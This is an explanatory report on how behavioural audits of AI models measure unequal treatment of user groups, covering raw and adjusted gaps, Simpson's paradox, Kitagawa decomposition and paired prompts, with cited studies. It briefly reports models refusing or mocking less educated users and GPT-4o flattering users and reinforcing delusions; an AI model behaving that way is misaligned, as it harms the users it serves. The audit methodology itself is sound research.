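# When balancing removes apparent disparities in audits of AI model behaviour

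## What an audit of unequal treatment compares

A behavioural audit tests an AI model by studying its responses to requests, without examining its internal workings. The auditor either sends the requests or collects ones that people have already sent. Many such audits look for unequal treatment, such as a chatbot refusing one group of users more often than another, or suggesting a lower salary to a Black user than to a white user with the same job offer. The auditor may find a difference in a first comparison, then see it shrink, vanish or change direction once the comparison covers only similar requests. The figures can look the same whether the groups had asked for different things and the model treated them alike all along, or the adjustment removed the unequal treatment from the comparison.

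In social science, an "audit" is a field experiment that measures discrimination. Researchers and community organisers in the United States developed the method in the 1970s to study housing. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that people who study algorithms now use the word for almost any empirical study, including studies with no experiment. The difference matters because researchers who only observe can't choose the requests they study.

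### What auditors score

Every audit needs an outcome, a feature of the response that the auditor can count or measure. Refusal is the clearest example. Yet many auditors discard refusals before scoring, on the reasonable ground that "I can't assist with that request" gives a bias detector nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what that step discards by giving three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans in the first dataset and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. The other two models refused nothing.

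Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven bias-scoring instruments, some of them word lists and others language models acting as judges. None identified the disparity. Adding the refusals reduced the disparity reported by the two judges that could tell responses apart. A judge that reads one courteous refusal at a time cannot detect that another group receives fewer of them. Any disparity is a difference between two sets of responses, so nobody can find one by inspecting a single response.

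Other outcomes concern the answer itself. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short biographies of an imaginary user before multiple-choice questions and measured both accuracy and refusals. Claude Opus, then a leading model, refused foreign users with little education almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. Reading the refusals by hand, the researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Much newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the audit is still a good example of how many outcomes can be measured from one set of requests.

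Whether an audit finds unequal treatment can also depend on which outcome it measures. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of users who stated their age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The researchers measured hedging by counting words such as "might" and "could" per hundred words of advice. The study used only 30 prompts, with one response to each version, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4. It does show that an auditor who counted only refusals would have reported equal treatment.

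Some auditors ask models for answers that need no interpretation. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had models answer yes or no to medical and legal questions and give a single dollar figure for the starting salary a user should request. They used only questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. Without that restriction, they could not call a difference between groups bias, because when the right answer to a medical question depends on sex, men and women should get different answers.

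### Where the requests come from

An auditor who works from recorded conversations sees what people really ask, but can't control what the prompts contain, as an auditor who writes them can. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses recorded conversations to audit how AI companions respond to vulnerable users. The companions' responses varied with who the user was, but on Character.AI and Replika, two popular companion services, they varied more with what the user brought to the conversation. People in different groups may bring different things, so a difference in how groups are treated may partly reflect what their members brought rather than who they are.

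Some audits use a mixed design. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) started from 1.1 million real English prompts to ChatGPT and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. This keeps the requests realistic while letting the researchers vary the user's identity. They used only the opening message of each chat, because a different first response might have led the user to write something else next.

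Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, combined the two sources the other way round, with fixed questions and real accounts. They had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste set questions into their own accounts, where the chatbot can draw on memory or past activity. When the researchers asked the bare models for company recommendations, 93% of responses included Tesla, compared with 35% in users' accounts. An audit that sends isolated prompts to a model with no memory may therefore miss differences that build up in ordinary use, or find differences that ordinary use would remove.

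A model's responses can also vary with the interface and the date. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations with two versions of ChatGPT, some through the ordinary chat window and some through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use. Harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were nearly twice as intense in GPT-4o through the API as in the chat window. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed. If an auditor compares one group's responses from March with another's from May, any difference could therefore reflect a change in the model as well as the difference in group.

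### Raw and adjusted gaps

An audit has to separate the identity cue from the content of a request. The *identity cue* is anything in the input that signals the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues used four: a name stored in the chatbot's memory, an explicit description such as "Black male", a request rewritten in African American English, and an earlier conversation. The *content* is what the request asks for and the facts it supplies, apart from who is asking.

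Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests from each of two groups. It refuses 16% of group A's and 6% of group B's. The *raw gap*, the difference in average outcome before any adjustment, is 10 percentage points. Now suppose the auditor sorts the requests by topic and finds this:

| | Questions about medication | Other questions | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 154 of 700 refused (22%) | 6 of 300 refused (2%) | 160 of 1,000 refused (16%) |
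| Group B | 44 of 200 refused (22%) | 16 of 800 refused (2%) | 60 of 1,000 refused (6%) |

Within each topic the chatbot refuses both groups at the same rate. Group A's overall rate is higher because group A asks about medication more often, and the chatbot is wary of medication. Statisticians call this *confounding*: some feature differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so the raw gap mixes its influence with that of group membership. (A pooled difference that disappears or reverses within every topic, as here, also goes by the name of Simpson's paradox.)

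*Balancing* means making the groups alike on chosen features before comparing them. An auditor can balance by writing identical requests for both groups, by comparing each request only with similar ones, by giving some requests more weight than others, or by estimating the group difference in an equation that also includes the chosen features. The *adjusted gap* is the difference that remains after balancing. In the example it is zero. If both groups had asked about medication equally often, the gap would still have been 10 points after sorting by topic.

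D'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, set these quantities out formally. Write Y for the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer), G for the group, X for the recorded content, and E for an average:

raw gap = E[Y | G = A] − E[Y | G = B]

adjusted gap at content x = E[Y | G = A, X = x] − E[Y | G = B, X = x]

Each value of x has its own adjusted gap, so a single overall figure is always an average across kinds of request. For example, lenders might approve men and women at different rates overall but at the same rate among applicants with the same income and credit score.

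D'Alessandro and colleagues add the causal mean difference, which also holds unrecorded factors fixed. If the auditor supplies the model's entire input, nothing is left unrecorded, so the adjusted gap equals the causal mean difference. With recorded conversations, the two can differ. For example, two questions may share the topic label "medication" when one is about a child's paracetamol dose and the other is about crushing opioid tablets.

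Real audits have the same problem. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often models refuse prompts connected with different demographic groups. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts and others in benign ones, so raw refusal rates partly reflect the benchmark's composition. This had inflated some of the raw estimates, but after adjustment for toxicity, gaps of up to 1.16% remained in Llama-3-8B and up to 2.16% in Teuken.

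### Two questions that audits run together

Asking whether a model treats groups differently can mean two things. It can mean asking whether the model would answer the same request differently if the user seemed to belong to another group. It can also mean asking whether the groups receive different treatment when they ask as they ordinarily do, with their own topics and ways of writing. These two questions can have different answers. In the medication example, the model would answer any given request the same way for either group, but it still refuses group A far more often.

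Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only the same-request question. They note that people in different groups write differently and about different topics, and that swapping the name on a prompt cannot detect bias that enters through these differences. Writing style is an example of a mediator, a feature through which group membership affects the outcome. An auditor who balances on a mediator may hide part of the difference they are trying to measure, a mistake known as over-matching.

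American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. As d'Alessandro and colleagues summarise it, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group, while disparate impact means relying on some other, poorly justified factor that happens to disadvantage the group. The match is imperfect because a gap in ordinary use does not by itself establish disparate impact, since the factor behind it may be well justified.

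### The experiment behind the design

The standard method for the same-request question is older than chatbots. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) asked whether American employers treated Black and white applicants differently. Survey data could not answer this because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record. These unrecorded traits are confounders too, since two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to the person hiring.

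They solved this by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, typically two stronger and two weaker for each advertisement. At each level of quality, they randomly chose which résumé carried a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and which carried a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the intended race.

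Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. The gap is 3.20 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for white names, about the same increase that eight more years of experience would have brought. Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés were alike in other respects (for example, they averaged 7.86 and 7.83 years of experience), so the raw gap needed no adjustment.

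The gap still varied, from 2.31 points among the weaker résumés to 4.09 among the stronger ones, so the overall gap depends partly on the mix of résumés the researchers sent. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledge that they measured callbacks rather than hiring. They add that a name only suggests race, some employers may not notice it, and the average African-American may not have such a distinctive name.

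The experiment is cheap to run on a language model. It is also cleaner in one respect, because a model tested without memory has no record of the first copy of a résumé when it sees the second, whereas an employer who received both under different names would probably notice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the role of hiring manager and showed each 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except for the name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters had found in 2022 with about 83,000 applications to large American companies. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points.

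### Fairness to users and fairness to people judged

In these hiring experiments, someone other than the applicant uses the model, and the model judges the applicant. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the people being judged third-person fairness, and fairness toward the user first-person fairness. Career advice that is more hedged for young men is a matter of first-person fairness. Third-person fairness covers a screening tool that passes over Lakisha's application, as well as the hiring, loan and medical triage decisions that Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

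The harms differ, and so may the law, but the problem of comparison is largely the same because the auditor has to separate a person's apparent group from everything else in the input. This report therefore uses evidence of both kinds, though findings from one do not automatically apply to the other. A job application normally has a name at the top, while a request to a chatbot often comes with none. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in roughly 15% of their chats. In the rest, any clue about who was asking had to come from elsewhere, such as the wording of the request.

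## Checking whether the groups asked for the same things

An auditor who finds a raw gap can start by checking whether the two groups sent the same kinds of request. This needs only a table, not a statistical model. The auditor labels each request by topic, counts each group's requests on each topic, and compares the groups' outcomes within each topic. Requests that share a feature, such as a topic, form what statisticians call a *stratum*.

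Whoever labels the requests by topic should not know which group sent each one or how the model responded, because seeing a refusal may make them quicker to call a question medical. The auditor should also settle the list of topics before looking at outcomes, because someone free to try many ways of sorting requests may well find one that shrinks the gap.

Suppose groups A and B each send a chatbot 1,000 requests, some medical and some about coding. It refuses 20% of the medical requests and 2% of the coding requests from each group.

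| | Medical requests | Coding requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 200 refused (20%) | 16 of 800 refused (2%) | 56 of 1,000 refused (5.6%) |
| Group B | 160 of 800 refused (20%) | 4 of 200 refused (2%) | 164 of 1,000 refused (16.4%) |

The model refuses group B almost three times as often as group A. As in the medication example, the whole gap comes from differences in what the two groups asked for.

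Suppose the model were slightly more lenient towards B, refusing 18% of B's medical requests and 1% of B's coding requests. That would be 144 medical refusals and 2 coding refusals, or 14.6% of B's total, while A's figure would stay at 5.6%. The model would refuse B less often than A on both medical and coding requests, but much more often overall. An auditor with only the totals would report a bias against B, even though the model slightly favours B.

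### Simpson's paradox

Both versions of the example are cases of Simpson's paradox. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson had described the phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses "Yule's association paradox" for a gap that appears in the total but in no stratum, and "association reversal" for a gap that points one way in the total and the other way in every stratum. Early Covid-19 data contained a real reversal. Because Italy's patients were older, a higher proportion of known cases died there than in China, even though the proportion was higher in China within every age group.

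Each group's overall refusal rate is the average of its rates on each topic, weighted by each topic's share of the group's requests. For group A that is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Group B's average puts a weight of 0.8 on medical requests, where refusals are common, and this raises the average by more than the two points of leniency lower it.

A reversal is impossible when both groups have the same mix of topics, because the group with the lower rate in every topic then also has the lower average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversal is also impossible if one group's lowest rate in any topic is above the other group's highest. In the example, the ranges overlap almost completely (2% to 20% for A, 1% to 18% for B), so which group has the higher overall rate depends on the mix of topics.

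The overall rates can reverse even when the mixes are less lopsided than 80/20 against 20/80. If medical requests make up 20% of A's total and the model applies the lenient rates to B, B's overall refusal rate exceeds A's once medical requests make up more than about 27% of B's total. A small difference in topics is enough because refusal rates differ by only a point or two between the groups but by eighteen points between the topics.

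Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggest that reversals occur in fewer than 3% of tables filled at random. Auditors can take little reassurance from this, because real groups don't choose their topics at random and the same requests can be sorted in dozens of ways.

Whether an equal mix of requests protects the comparison also depends on how the auditor measures the gap. It protects differences in percentage points, but can fail to protect the odds ratio, a common measure in medical research that divides one group's odds of an outcome by the other's. Suppose groups A and B each split their requests evenly between two topics. The model refuses 50% of A's requests and 90% of B's on one topic, and 10% of A's and 50% of B's on the other. The difference is 40 points in each topic and 40 points overall. The odds ratio is 9 in each topic but 5.4 overall. So an odds ratio can change when an auditor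 sorts the requests by topic, even though the groups asked for the same things.

### Dividing a gap into two parts

The table shows that the mix of topics matters, but an auditor will usually want to know how much of the gap it accounts for. Demographers had the same problem with death rates, since a place with many old people will have a higher death rate than an equally healthy place with a younger population. They already had ways to estimate how much of a difference came from age, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025) recounts. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa contributed a way to divide the difference between two rates into one component for the make-up of the populations and another for the rates within each age group.

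The method carries over to refusals. For each topic, write sA and sB for the share of each group's requests on that topic, and rA and rB for the rate at which the model refuses them. Taking the gap as B minus A, since B has the higher total:

part due to different requests = sum over topics of (sB − sA) × (rA + rB) / 2

part due to different treatment = sum over topics of (rB − rA) × (sA + sB) / 2

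The two parts always add up to the raw gap. Here are both versions of the example, in percentage points:

| | Same rates for both groups | Leniency towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests: medical | 0.6 × 20 = 12.0 | 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 |
| Different requests: coding | −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 | −0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9 |
| **Part due to different requests** | **10.8** | **10.5** |
| Different treatment: medical | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
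| Different treatment: coding | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| **Part due to different treatment** | **0** | **−1.5** |
| **Raw gap** | **10.8** | **9.0** |

The part of the gap due to different requests is the gap that would exist if each group kept its own mix of topics but the model refused both groups at the same rate within each topic. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* (2025) interprets the formula this way, with mothers' ages in place of topics.

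Why use averages? The treatment part has to weight the topics somehow, and neither group's mix has a better claim than the other's. With A's mix, which is mostly coding, the model's leniency towards B comes to 1.2 points. With B's mix it comes to 1.8. The formula takes the midpoint. Kitagawa also had a version with three components, which keeps the interaction between mix and rates separate. With A as the baseline, it divides the 9.0 points into 10.8 for requests, −1.2 for treatment and −0.6 for the interaction. None of these figures is wrong, but an auditor should say which weights produced the one reported. (The choice becomes more involved when there are many strata to combine, a problem for the section on matching and regression.)

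The "treatment" term in the formula may also include more than treatment, because it measures any difference that remains within topics, whatever the cause. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), which uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, cautions that the decomposition is only arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism. A difference in death rates at the same age could come from differences in healthcare use or in how doctors fill in death certificates. In an audit, a difference within a topic could arise because the groups' requests differ in ways the topic labels don't capture.

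### Berkeley admissions

The best-known example of sorting a raw gap into strata comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. With so many applicants, chance could hardly explain a gap of nine points. But individual departments chose whom to admit, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), compared men and women department by department. These are the six largest departments:

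| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and men in the other two, so the reversal is not quite complete. But no department had a gap in men's favour close to the overall 15 points. More than half of the men had applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women.

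Kitagawa's formula splits the gap into two parts. With the rounded rates in the table, the gap (men minus women) is 14.2 points. Differences in where men and women applied account for 17.7 points, and differences within departments account for −3.5 points, in favour of women.

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), a textbook extract, adjusts the figures in another way, weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its share of all 4,526 applicants. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's lead comes from department A, and without it both averages are 33%. A single stratum can therefore determine the direction of an adjusted gap, which is a good reason to publish the whole table.

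Bickel and colleagues found a significant bias against women in four of the 85 departments they could compare, and against men in six. After adjusting for department, they found a small overall bias in favour of women. They concluded that the admissions committees had on the whole been fair, and that the inequality arose earlier, because women had been "shunted by their socialization and education toward fields of graduate study" that were more crowded and less well funded.

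But nobody can tell from admission rates why women applied where they did. Some departments may have put women off by the way they advertised or by a reputation for treating women badly. If so, sorting applicants by department would hide part of the discrimination. A university that gave fewer places to the subjects women preferred could also produce a table like this one, even if its admissions committees were fair.

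The figures don't include applicants' qualifications either. If the women who applied to a mostly male department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would suggest unfair treatment. The statistician William Kruskal also pointed out to Bickel that an unrecorded feature, such as an applicant's home state, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. If so, comparing men and women within a department would not isolate the effect of sex.

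These objections limit what adjusting for department can establish, which is roughly whether a department treated its male and female applicants differently. They don't show that Berkeley's committees discriminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes department as a mediator, assuming that gender influenced which department an applicant chose. It defends adjusting for department because a charge of discrimination often concerns one particular route from gender to outcome. Someone asking about the university as a whole might reasonably want to count the other routes too.

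The same is true of the chatbot. Group B may send more medical questions because its members find it harder to see a doctor, or fewer coding questions because an earlier version of the model worked badly for them. The decomposition would assign 10.5 points to "different requests" in either case.

### When the total hides differences

So far the total has shown a gap that the strata did not, but a total can also hide differences within the strata. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied whether training a model to be less biased about gender makes it more biased about something else, an effect called bias spillover.

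They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The *ambiguous* version gives no more information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The *disambiguated* version adds that the male teacher has more experience and the female teacher has had bad reviews, so the right answer is the man. Half of the questions on each subject are ambiguous.

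The researchers trained three small open models on 3,847 of the gender questions using direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They compared each model's accuracy before and after training on gender questions they had held back and on questions about other characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in every model, so the gender training appeared to have helped with all of them.

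The questions about physical appearance look very different when sorted by type:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% (−11.0) | 47.3% to 72.5% (+25.1) | 68.7% to 75.1% (+6.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% (−14.3) | 68.0% to 88.2% (+20.3) | 62.8% to 65.7% (+3.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% (−2.4) | 66.9% to 75.6% (+8.8) | 77.5% to 80.7% (+3.2) |

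All three models got worse at recognising when they had too little information to answer. Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. The pattern isn't a true reversal, though Paraschou and colleagues liken it to Simpson's paradox, because accuracy would have had to fall on both types of question while rising overall. Instead it fell on one type and rose by more on the other, so the overall change was between the two. The two types were equally common before and after training, so there was hardly any change in mix that could have produced a reversal.

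(Mistral's mix did shift slightly, because the researchers scored only answers in the required format and Mistral gave more of those after training. By Kitagawa's formula, that shift accounts for about a third of a point.)

The hidden decline matters whatever it is called, but accuracy measures bias only indirectly. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model picked someone when it should have declined to, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it picked the person the stereotype would suggest. Falling accuracy on ambiguous questions and rising accuracy on the others could also mean that the models had simply become more willing to pick someone. The evidence from Mistral and Llama is firmer than the evidence from Qwen, because the paper's table of Qwen's results on ambiguous questions contains at least one misprint, a p-value of 1.611 when a probability cannot exceed 1. The declines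 for Mistral and Llama are also much larger.

Cancellation like this can also hide unequal treatment of users. Suppose groups A and B each send 500 medical and 500 coding requests. The model refuses 24% of A's medical requests and 18% of B's, but 2% of A's coding requests and 8% of B's. It refuses 13% of each group's requests overall, so the raw gap is zero. The treatment part of Kitagawa's formula is also zero, because A's refusal rate is six points higher than B's on medical requests and six points lower on coding requests. The difference is visible only when the results are separated by topic, so an auditor who sorts requests by topic only after finding a raw gap would miss it.

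### How finely to sort

Stratifying helps only if the requests within each stratum are alike. Suppose the earlier model, which treats everyone the same, refuses 40% of medical questions about drug doses and 10% of other medical questions. If a third of B's medical questions and half of A's are about doses, the model refuses 20% of B's medical questions and 25% of A's. The table would then show a five-point gap within the medical stratum, although the model treats identical requests identically. Broad strata can also hide unequal treatment if the group that the model treats worse sends milder questions.

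Dividing the strata further is the natural response, but it soon leaves too few requests in each stratum. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that when people are divided by several characteristics at once, the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and the statistical power of comparing large groups is lost. The same happens with features of requests. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a request mentions a child or names a drug, define 1,024 strata. The 2,000 requests in the example would average about two per stratum, and many strata would contain requests from only one group, with nothing to compare them to.

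The estimates become too imprecise well before that. In the version where the model is lenient towards B, it refuses 18% of B's 800 medical requests and 20% of A's 200. The 95% margin of error on that two-point difference is about six points either way. The auditor could be confident that the model refuses B more often overall, and that topic explains most or all of the gap, but could not say that the model favours B within either topic. Dividing the medical requests evenly into ten narrower subjects would leave 20 from A and 80 from B in each, with a margin of about 19 points. At Berkeley, only 25 women applied to department B, so one more admission would have raised the women's rate there by four points.

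## Sending the same request under different identities

Sorting requests into strata makes two groups alike only on the features the auditor recorded. An auditor who controls the input can instead use *paired prompts*, which are copies of a request that differ only in the cue to the user's identity. The auditor collects several responses to each copy and subtracts one copy's average score from the other's. The average of these differences over all the requests is the estimated gap.

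The chatbot that was slightly lenient towards group B refused 18% of B's medical requests and 1% of B's coding requests, against 20% and 2% for group A. If the auditor sends all 2,000 requests twice, once under each group's identity, and the leniency is a reaction to who is asking, the model will refuse 11% of the copies sent as A and 9.5% of those sent as B. The gap of −1.5 points equals the "different treatment" part of Kitagawa's formula, because pooling the two equal sets of requests gives the average of the two groups' mixes. The 10.5 points that came from different requests disappear because both identities now send the same ones.

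If refusal rates differed only because B's medical questions were milder than A's, the paired gap would be zero. Paired prompts can therefore distinguish this explanation from the model treating A and B differently, which a table of refusals by topic can't do.

### Why pairing sharpens the estimate

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the auditor scores each response for helpfulness, and the scores vary mostly because some requests are easier to answer well than others. If the auditor compares 400 requests from A with a different 400 from B, one group may get a higher average just because its requests are easier. In a pair, an easy request raises both scores, so its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other.

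variance of the average difference = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / n

Here σA and σB are the standard deviations of the scores under each identity, ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, and n is the number of pairs. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Scores from separate sets of requests are uncorrelated, so the standard error is √(8/400), or 0.141. With pairs and a correlation of 0.9, it is √(0.8/400), or 0.045. A true gap of 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance in the unpaired audit but fairly clear in the paired one. To match that precision without pairing, the auditor would need 4,000 requests from each group.

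The benefit depends on the correlation. If it were only 0.2, the standard error would be 0.126, hardly better than without pairing. This can happen when most of the variation comes from the model's own inconsistency, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging several responses to each copy reduces this noise:

variance of the average difference = (variance of the true gap between requests + 2 × noise variance / m) / n

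where m is the number of responses to each copy. In the example, if identity has the same effect on every request, the noise variance is 0.4, and four responses per copy would halve the standard error to 0.022. If the effect varies from request to request, extra responses do nothing about that variation, and only more requests will help. So an auditor who can afford a fixed number of responses, and wants only the average gap, does best to spend them on new requests.

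Repeated responses are still useful because they show how often the answer to an identical prompt changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) calls this the noise floor. It cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled substances. If an auditor changed a patient's race and 15% of these controlled-substance decisions changed, the difference might be only noise.

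Young and Matthews also gave both copies in a pair the same sampling seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. The copies therefore share some of their randomness, which should raise the correlation.

### Pairs with yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, only the pairs with different decisions show which group the model favours. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same decision to both applicants in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it advanced only the applicant with the white name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, is the gap of 2.12 points. If names made no systematic difference, each figure would be about 698, and chance would seldom move it by more than 40. (The standard version of this calculation is McNemar's test.)

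The gap between two groups can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues took one response to each résumé, with the model's randomness set to zero, so they can't tell how many of the differences were due to race. Some may have been due to a particular name, or to any change in the text.

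Pairs that share material are also not fully independent evidence. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so their 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 postings. To account for this, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings, and this didn't change any of their conclusions.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues made the first large use of this method on real requests in an OpenAI study published in October 2024 and presented the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and matched the chats' opening messages to 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, grouped into nine broader domains. About two-thirds of messages fitted none of the tasks, so they also tested a random sample of all chats.

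One message, from a public collection of chats, was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony, and about half the time when it was Ashley.

A single pair of responses to this message would prove little. If ChatGPT chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin for everyone, a quarter of pairs would still give Ashley education and Anthony engineering. Another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero for the coin toss. For the actual responses, taking Ashley's split as exactly even, the calculation is:

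0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

This is also the difference between the two names' rates of education projects, 50% and 5%.

The researchers couldn't read hundreds of thousands of private chats themselves, so they used GPT-4o to judge the pairs of responses. At first they told it which response had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, even when they swapped the groups. They then hid which group had received each response and asked GPT-4o to work out which response a stereotype would assign to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders.

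Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in response quality by gender or race, on measures including accuracy and clarity. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs from random chats, but the rate depended heavily on the task. It was above 2% for story requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. An audit that reported only the average over all chats would have missed most of this variation.

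The study was large enough to detect small differences. With 100,000 random prompts, the judge rated the response to the female name as the simpler one 52.1% of the time, which was significantly different from the 50% that would mean no difference. Too little data is therefore an unlikely reason for the study finding no difference in quality. A judge that is poor at recognising quality would be a more plausible explanation.

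When Eloundou and colleagues asked people to rate some of the same pairs, the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with them on the direction of gender stereotypes 90% of the time, but on stereotypes about Hispanic and white users only 42% of the time. The low rates of gender stereotyping are therefore much better supported than the low rates of racial stereotyping. OpenAI has still kept using the method, which became part of its standard model evaluations, according to its *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024).

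### What later audits have added

Later researchers have tested models from more companies and taken more care over noise. American doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients, so Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients in pain, changing only race and sex. In their larger study they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, some with the patient's identity stated explicitly and some with only a name.

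None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 69 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Differences in the models' pain ratings were all reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid prescriptions is weaker, and the smaller of the two studies couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

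Audits of decisions about people have more often found a gap, usually in favour of women and minorities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched six models on three tasks, including hiring, for biases that the models leave out of their stated reasoning. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 biases about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured female applicants, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gender gap.

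### Rating real applicants for teaching jobs

None of these audits compares a paired gap with the raw gap in the same material. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, using real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Their sample was the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a video interview. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 10% were Hispanic and 39% were white.

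Each model read the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers first calculated the adverse impact ratio, a raw comparison that American regulators use, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. A ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign under the regulators' "four-fifths rule".

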